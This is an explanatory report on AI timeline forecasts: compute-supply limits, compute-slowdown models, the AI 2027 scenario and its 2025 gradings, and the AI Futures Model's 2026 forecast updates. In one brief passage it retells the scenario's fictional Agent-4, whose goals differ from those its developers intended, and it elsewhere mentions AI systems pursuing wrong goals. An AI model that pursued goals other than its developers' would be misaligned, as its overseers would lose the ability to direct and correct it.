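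Suppose that world output grows 3% a year and that AI investment rises from 0.6% to 3% of it. After ten years, companies would be buying about 390 times as much computing each year as they do now. If investment rose to 15% of world output, the level that GATE's more cautious planner chooses, they would buy about 1,900 times as much, and at 24% about 3,100 times. All three are well below the 9,500 times that supply would reach if it kept growing at its present rate for ten years. A theory that assumes such growth therefore needs much faster improvement in chips, or an economy that AI has already made much larger.

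GATE does not limit electricity supply. Its only energy limit concerns the heat that computers give off, and the stock of computers could grow ten-billion-fold before reaching it. At $40,000 each, $25 trillion would buy 625 million H100s. At a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, they would draw 625 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's average electricity generation. Erdil and colleagues suggest adding electricity and chip manufacturing as explicit limits. Local opposition could also delay power lines and data centres.

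Manufacturers need specialised machines to print the circuits of AI chips, and other equipment to package each processor with stacks of fast memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of this memory, so a new processor factory is of little use unless they expand too. GATE represents the whole supply chain with one cost formula, so users can make expansion more expensive but can't simulate a shortage of one part.

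Delays in moving data may limit training even when chips are plentiful. The GATE paper cites a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, which found that these delays could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 in 2025, it would reach the lower figure in about two years and the higher one in about six. Once these delays became the limit, adding more chips to a single run would help much less.

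### How a hardware slowdown would affect AI's abilities

In GATE, progress in algorithms depends on research spending, so a shortage of chips would not slow it as long as companies kept paying researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes instead that algorithms improve only through experiments, and that the supply of computing power limits those experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker write the time horizon Y as a function of effective training compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Algorithms improve according to

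dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute. λ measures the effect of more experiments, and β here measures how much harder progress becomes as algorithms improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

where s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. A slowdown thus reduces progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and through slower algorithmic progress. With the paper's figure of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, the two effects are almost equally large.

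The rule only works if s is constant, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred from two trends. The time horizon measured by the research organisation METR doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's computing for training and experiments also grew exponentially. They reconstructed OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which GPUs the company used and how fully it used them.

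They also tested the assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Models within each family use nearly the same training methods but different amounts of compute, so the comparison separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for models that had not used their training compute most efficiently. They estimated s at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long.

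This is moderate support, since most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

### The projected delays

They used OpenAI's projections for spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They extended the 2029–2030 growth rate beyond 2030 and assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. The table shows how much later AI reaches several milestones than it would if the old trend continued.

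| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra compute brings diminishing returns | 7 years |

The last row may be the most important for planning. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker allowed s to fall as training compute grew, the models in their test fitted slightly better, and the delay for one-week tasks more than tripled. A small bend in the curve therefore matters more than the choice between one-week and one-month tasks, but 30 data points can hardly confirm or rule it out.

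The dates also depend on the seven-month doubling time. If the horizon grows faster before 2028, more of the doublings will happen before the slowdown begins, and the delay for any given task will be shorter. The spending path is equally uncertain because it reflects one company's plans in 2025, and the paper presents it mainly as an illustration.

If AI investment stopped rising as a share of world output, computing would grow only through cheaper chips and a larger economy, by about 1.55-fold a year. OpenAI's computing and the time horizon each grew about 3.3-fold a year in the past. Under the same rule, these figures imply that the horizon would double every 19 months instead of every seven.

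Including human researchers changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI systems could do much of the research themselves and needed few additional experiments, progress could speed up even while the supply of chips grew slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume this does not happen, so the delays they project apply only as long as experiments remain the main constraint on research.

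## The AI 2027 scenario and how it has held up

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes what could happen if AI systems take over most AI research. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops an AI in March 2027 that programs as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply. By December it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's computing power grows at its normal rate throughout 2027, so the faster progress comes from better algorithms.

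Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In the forecasting model they published with it, 2027 was the most likely year for the first "superhuman coder", but the median was 2028. The authors' own most likely years were 2027 or 2028, with medians from 2028 to 2030. The medians are later because such an AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it.

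### How the authors developed the scenario

Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021 with "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI. He had meant to continue until AI reached human level, but stopped at 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions, Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had rewritten the text of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging.

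*AI 2027* forecasts the period up to the end of 2026 mostly by extending trends in computing, algorithms and benchmark scores. It describes its later forecasts as much less certain, because AI would begin to change those trends.

They also drew on war games. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they had run more than a dozen, with hundreds of participants, and later games included AI company researchers and congressional staff. Each game takes four hours and starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. They started the games there because it was the last point in the story that felt anywhere near a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few with a world war. Because every game starts with a superhuman coder already built, the games are evidence about how people might react to rapid progress, but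 not about whether progress will be rapid. Hundreds of people also commented on drafts, and the company FutureSearch made independent forecasts.

### Assumptions about computing power

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, measured computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as many chips. He expected the leading company's share of the stock to rise from about 5% to 20%, so its computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year.

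The company also changes what it uses its chips for.

| Use of the leading company's computing power | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Over this period the company's average computing power grows from 250,000 to 15 million H100-equivalents, and the amount used for experiments grows more than 500-fold. The authors agree with Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that a shortage of experiments limits research, but expect companies to respond by moving chips to experiments from customer use and large training runs. Dean called this breakdown of computing power by use a best guess and was more confident in his figures for total supply.

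Those figures have been fairly accurate. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported just over 15 million in January. He expected the leading company to have 9% of the world's stock, about 1.6 million, in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at 1.7 million. Dean also expected the leading company to use 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

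### How much AI speeds up research

AI 2027 describes the effect of AI on research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. The table shows the multipliers in the scenario.

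| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

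AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

To estimate the time between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, first asked how long human researchers would need without AI's help and with a fixed supply of hardware. They then shortened this time with a multiplier that rises as AI improves. If people alone would need T years, and the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b along the way, the step takes

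T × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

years. The next table applies this formula to their central estimates.

| Step | People alone | Multiplier | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

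AI thus does 118 years of human research in about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's full simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of about a year. Their 80% interval for how long people would need for the last step without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would come after 2100, even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. The scenario dates events to precise months without showing this uncertainty. FutureSearch's four forecasters expected a slower first step, with a median of 0.55 years compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

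The multipliers are mostly judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast and research as a whole five times as fast. Faster coding alone would speed up research fivefold only if coding took up about 80% of researchers' time. They expected additional gains because a company with abundant coders could concentrate on its most promising projects. They based the multiplier of 25 largely on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

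The largest multipliers are the hardest to defend. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speedup would take. AI researchers could reach it by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using 25 times less computing per experiment. Any one of these improvements would be remarkable. More chips can't make up for a shortfall, because the multiplier compares research with and without AI on the same hardware.

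### How the events follow from the numbers

OpenBrain trains its AI systems to be good at AI research, because a company whose research is 50% faster pulls ahead of its competitors. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so in mid-2026 its government merges the country's AI projects and sends most new chips to one site. This is not enough to catch up, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2.

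In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because experiments still take time and chips. OpenBrain now has plenty of coders, so it trains Agent-3 in the skills it still lacks, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. By June, most of the human researchers can no longer contribute usefully.

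Each country's computing supply also determines the politics. In August the White House considers seizing other companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing from 20% to 50%. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed, and Agent-4's goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, superintelligence arrives in December.

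### The date of the first superhuman coder

All of these dates depend on when the first superhuman coder arrives, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates partly from the time horizon. The authors started with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of slightly more than a year on METR's kind of test. The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. A working year is about 4,000 times as long as half an hour, so AI needs 12 doublings:

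4 × (1 − 0.85^12) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 23 months

Counting from spring 2025, this growth would finish in early 2027. If every doubling took four months, the same growth would take 48 months and finish in 2029.

The 15% assumption therefore brings the date forward by two years. It also makes the starting point almost irrelevant, since starting with a horizon of one minute instead of 30 would delay the superhuman coder by only two months. Under this formula, the horizon reaches any length, even a million years, within 27 months. The blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model, and a commenter there later singled out the corresponding parameter in the replacement model.

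The forecasters expected faster doublings because they thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two, and that AI would speed up its own development. They also gave some weight to steady doubling. One of them added that they had formed their views before METR published its horizon data. The published calculation is therefore less important to their beliefs, but readers also can't check those beliefs by checking the calculation. In May 2025, Lifland lengthened his forecast somewhat after receiving feedback. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model and put full coding automation three to five years later.

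### The authors' own gradings

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each quantity they calculated a pace, where 50% means progress was half as fast as predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65%. The table shows some of the results.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
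|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing. To keep these from dominating the result, the graders averaged within each category and then across categories. Their choice is reasonable, because hardware forecasts are weak evidence of whether AI is improving as fast as the scenario requires. It also produced a lower grade than a simple average of all the predictions (75%) or the median (84%). Computing was mostly on pace, although the graders thought no company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February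 2025.

The grade for the time-horizon prediction depends on the version used, because the graph published in 2025 contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecast's model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027.

AI's effect on research speed got a grade of only 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one author said this was mostly because they had changed their estimate of the starting value. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. By early 2026, the authors thought AI's effect in late 2025 was about what they had originally believed it to be in early 2025. This is a serious miss because the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

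If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 they repeated the exercise and found a pace of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. The increase may not mean that progress sped up, because they also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had scored badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also graded AI's effect on research inside companies separately from its effect outside.

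They said their largest error was their prediction about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects or made computing an overriding priority. The scenario was closer on China's technical position, putting the best Chinese models about six months behind, while a comparison of benchmark scores suggested four months.

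### Naam's comparison with research inside AI companies

Benchmarks are tidier than real work, so an AI system that does well on them may be much less useful to researchers than its scores suggest. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who had already written a sceptical essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), examined this difference in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). Using AI companies' data on the tasks their own staff gave to AI, he calculated that AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, and 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes at Google.

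He compared these horizons with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long. That figure may be an understatement, because the AI Futures Project's corrected trajectory reaches three working weeks by the end of 2026, 450 times as long as 16 minutes.

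OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, allows a rough check. It gives the share of tasks that AI agents completed in March and October, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The last two columns below assume that the success rate falls with task length along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which METR also uses.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
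|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The result for October agrees with Naam's, although he had raised his figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks. It also supports his claim that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecast. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. AI was therefore improving quickly on tasks it could only sometimes do, but was still unreliable on short ones. Each curve has only two points, so the 80% figures are long extrapolations and the 50% figures are more trustworthy.

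Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software to run finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate the improvement.

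Part of Naam's gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap between the ECI-based estimate and OpenAI's data would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. *AI 2027* had allowed for a gap of that size by predicting that a one-year horizon on the benchmark would correspond to about four months on real work. The same correction would still leave the time horizons in the scenario's own trajectory about 45 times too long.

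The forecasters had answered some of this criticism before Naam made it. In August 2026 they wrote that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and they gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. This is a better measure for a theory about research speed, but companies measure it mainly by surveying their own staff. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider group of forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Naam's evidence therefore counts against *AI 2027*'s speed more than it supports the slow forecasts that were common in 2025.

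Internal measures at two AI companies also give some direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI progress. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If algorithms account for half of progress, as the scenario assumes, a multiplier of about 1.3 on algorithmic progress would explain the difference, slightly below the 1.5 that the scenario gives for early 2026. Additional computing power could explain it just as well. METR found that an internal index at Anthropic rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research was probably the main reason. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could account for much of that acceleration.

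## The AI Futures Model and its changing forecasts

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model behind its *AI 2027* scenario. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a single simulation that runs from AI that helps programmers to superintelligence. It gave later dates for full coding automation than the old model, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group moved its forecasts earlier three times during 2026, and by November it again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

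### How labour and computing produce software progress

In the model, software improves because researchers run experiments. They choose an experiment, write the code for it and run it on the company's chips. How much they learn depends on how many experiments they complete and how well they choose them, a skill the authors call research taste. In simplified form, the equations are

X = [w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

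growth rate of S = r × X × T ÷ R

L is coding labour, which combines the work of people and AI, and E is experiment compute. X is the amount of experimental work the company completes in a year, and w sets the relative importance of labour and compute. T is research taste and S is algorithmic efficiency. R is the total research so far, or X × T added up over time. ρ and r have the same roles as in Davidson's model.

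In the first equation, faster coding has a limited effect. This example uses w = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, with today's L and E set to 1. If AI multiplies coding labour by 20 while experiment compute stays the same, the company completes 2.7 times as much experimental work. Even with unlimited coding labour, it would complete only four times as much. Research taste multiplies the whole result, so a company that learns twice as much from each experiment progresses twice as fast with the same chips.

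Better algorithms and larger training runs both raise effective compute, which determines how well the next AI system writes code and chooses experiments. A better system then raises L and T. Chips therefore affect progress through both experiments and training runs. The AI Futures Model uses projections of computing and human staff that are entered by hand, whereas GATE calculates how many chips the world will build.

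### Three stages of automation

In the AI Futures Model, AI automates coding first. Some coding tasks are harder than others, and the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve's upper limit is set above 100%, because with a limit of exactly 100%, some tasks would always be left to people. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

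In the second stage, AI takes over the choice of experiments. The AI Futures Model measures an AI system's skill at this, called research taste, in standard deviations above the median human researcher. It originally assumed that the best researchers, about three standard deviations above the median, had 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would then have about 51 times the median researcher's taste (3.7³). Nobody has observed a researcher that good, so the figure is a long extrapolation. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate for the best researchers from 3.7 to 4, a small change that raises the result at nine standard deviations from 51 to 64.

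The model's way of combining human taste is also questionable. It averages over a company's researchers, so the top 0.3% account for only about 1% of the total. In practice they may matter much more, because they decide what everyone else works on.

The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). At roughly this point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

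After that, the speed of progress depends on whether research taste improves fast enough to make up for research getting harder. With Davidson's r of 1.25 and no additional chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the last if doublings improve taste by more than 74%, and more time if they improve it by less. Along the way, AI becomes at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The final milestone is superintelligence.

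### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

Nobody can calculate from first principles how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Model instead extrapolates from something observable today to a guess at its value at the milestone. In December 2025 the model used only the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding uplift and revenue.

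**Time horizon** is the easiest of the three to measure, because METR tests AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. But it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon requires less additional effective compute than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one assumption can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model avoids some of these choices by treating coding and research taste as one skill, but it can't show whether one of them delays the other.

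**Revenue** is easy to observe, and it reflects what customers will pay for. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which takes about a year. The forecasters expected this growth to slow soon and used rates of five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months, so a forecaster who can't tell whether an Automated Coder would bring in ten or a hundred times today's revenue can't predict its arrival to within a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company reserves for customers, so it can rise without any improvement in coding.

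**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The authors give it the most weight because it measures what the first stage is about, they are more confident about its value at the milestone than about the corresponding time horizon or revenue, and they think it follows a simpler curve. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1, which should grow roughly exponentially until shortly before the milestone.

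Nobody has measured uplift well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at 4x in an April 2026 survey. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, which probably means a higher figure for coding alone.

### A date from coding uplift

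The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x at the time, an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months. The quantity that doubles therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with each of the three numbers.

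| Uplift in August 2026 | Months per doubling | Uplift at the milestone | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 | 32x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 | 20x | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 | 20x | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 | 20x | April 2030 |

The full model's median uplift at the milestone is 32x. The simple calculation uses 20x instead because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. This changes the forecast date by only four months. Uncertainty about today's uplift matters far more, since the METR study's estimates give dates about 20 to 31 months later than the Anthropic survey does.

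The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over working without AI thus grew twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

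Kokotajlo argued that staff who overestimate their uplift don't necessarily distort the doubling time. If the true gain was always a third of what they reported, for example, it still grew twelvefold. But some of the apparent growth may still come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently. The first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

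In the full model, the uplift data help to set the curve of coding automation. The curve must match today's uplift, reflect how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty, and reach the Automated Coder milestone at some level of effective compute. Forecasts based on time horizon or revenue find that level by extrapolating the chosen measure. Forecasts based on uplift take its current growth rate as an input, and the level follows from the curve. Uplift then grows faster as the milestone approaches, partly because AI is also speeding up research.

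All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weak support, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift values.

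### Changes to the model in August 2026

A better training method improves AI only once a company trains a model with it. Earlier versions of the simulation left out this delay, so an algorithmic discovery improved AI immediately. Since August, the simulation has explicitly included the leading company's training runs.

The delay matters most when progress is fast. Suppose a training run takes three months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they become only 1.3 times as efficient during the run. If they double in efficiency every month, they become eight times as efficient, and the finished model is far behind the best methods available. The change therefore makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. It also allows the authors to estimate how limits on computing for AI development would affect progress, which they needed for a scenario about slowing AI down.

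They also corrected a calibration error. The old version used the rate of progress that people would achieve without AI to work out how much effective compute each gain in ability required. It then projected ability forward with AI's help included, which made the milestones come too early. The error was small while AI contributed little to research, but it grew as AI's contribution increased.

The third change was to what the forecasts assume about delays. From August, all forecasts describe what will happen if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so someone who expects governments or companies to slow it down should expect later dates. Previously, documents accompanying the model had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, while some of the authors had assumed no such delays. Comparisons with the earlier forecasts are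 therefore a little uncertain.

### What the model leaves out

Unlike Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model does not account for the possibility that AI may eventually design better chips and help to build more factories. It also has no separate limit on training data, and in effect assumes that companies can improve their data as fast as their algorithms. Each author uses judgement to adjust the model's output for such omissions.

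Lifland forecasts a later date for the Automated Coder than the model does, mainly because the model may contain mistakes nobody has noticed. He also adjusted the *AI 2027* model's forecast for the superhuman coder, choosing a median of 2030 although the model gave December 2028, and he thinks the later date now looks better. He guesses that data shortages will cause some delay too, at least where companies can't rely fully on AI-generated data. After the Automated Coder, he expects faster progress than the model predicts, because AI will also automate hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy.

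Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He thought AI systems that misjudge their own results or pursue the wrong goals might hold back uplift even as their technical skill improves. But he also saw reason to raise the probability, because early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste on problems with checkable answers.

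To allow for automated hardware research, Halstead limited the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in each simulation. The limit was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or none, so at most half of the simulations could have a gap of more than five years. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because real research may include sequential steps that the model omits.

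Kokotajlo made the smallest adjustment, moving the model's date one month earlier because progress at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027* would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Like Lifland, he forecast faster progress after the Automated Coder than the model had.

### How the medians moved

The table's entries until August give each author's median date for the Automated Coder. The November update focused on the SAR, a later milestone.

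| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026, for the SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April move mainly to new time-horizon data. METR had revised its tests, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Over ten doublings, Kokotajlo's change saves 15 months. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he lowered that to one year, which saves about six more months. The doubling time came from test results, but he lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6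 had impressed him, and other forecasters could reasonably disagree with that judgment.

Commercial evidence also supported shorter timelines. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The forecasters also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters did.

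In August the uplift and revenue methods changed the basis of the forecast more than its result. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved about half a year earlier. The forecasters' 80% intervals still differed, mainly in their end dates. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three gave at least a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, but Lifland and Halstead also took seriously the possibility that it would take decades.

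### The November update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, where progress had roughly doubled in speed. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

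The 1.7 figure applies to all progress, so it implies much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. With the illustrative values used earlier, 1.7 times as much coding labour increases experimental work by only 28%. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, this speeds up overall progress by about 14%. Algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Without better research taste, that would require about twelve times as much coding labour.

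Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the authors now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would follow before 2028. The METR report influenced them most, but they also tried several extrapolations.

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
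| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks keep their trend | late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain acceleration | 2027 |
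| The full model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

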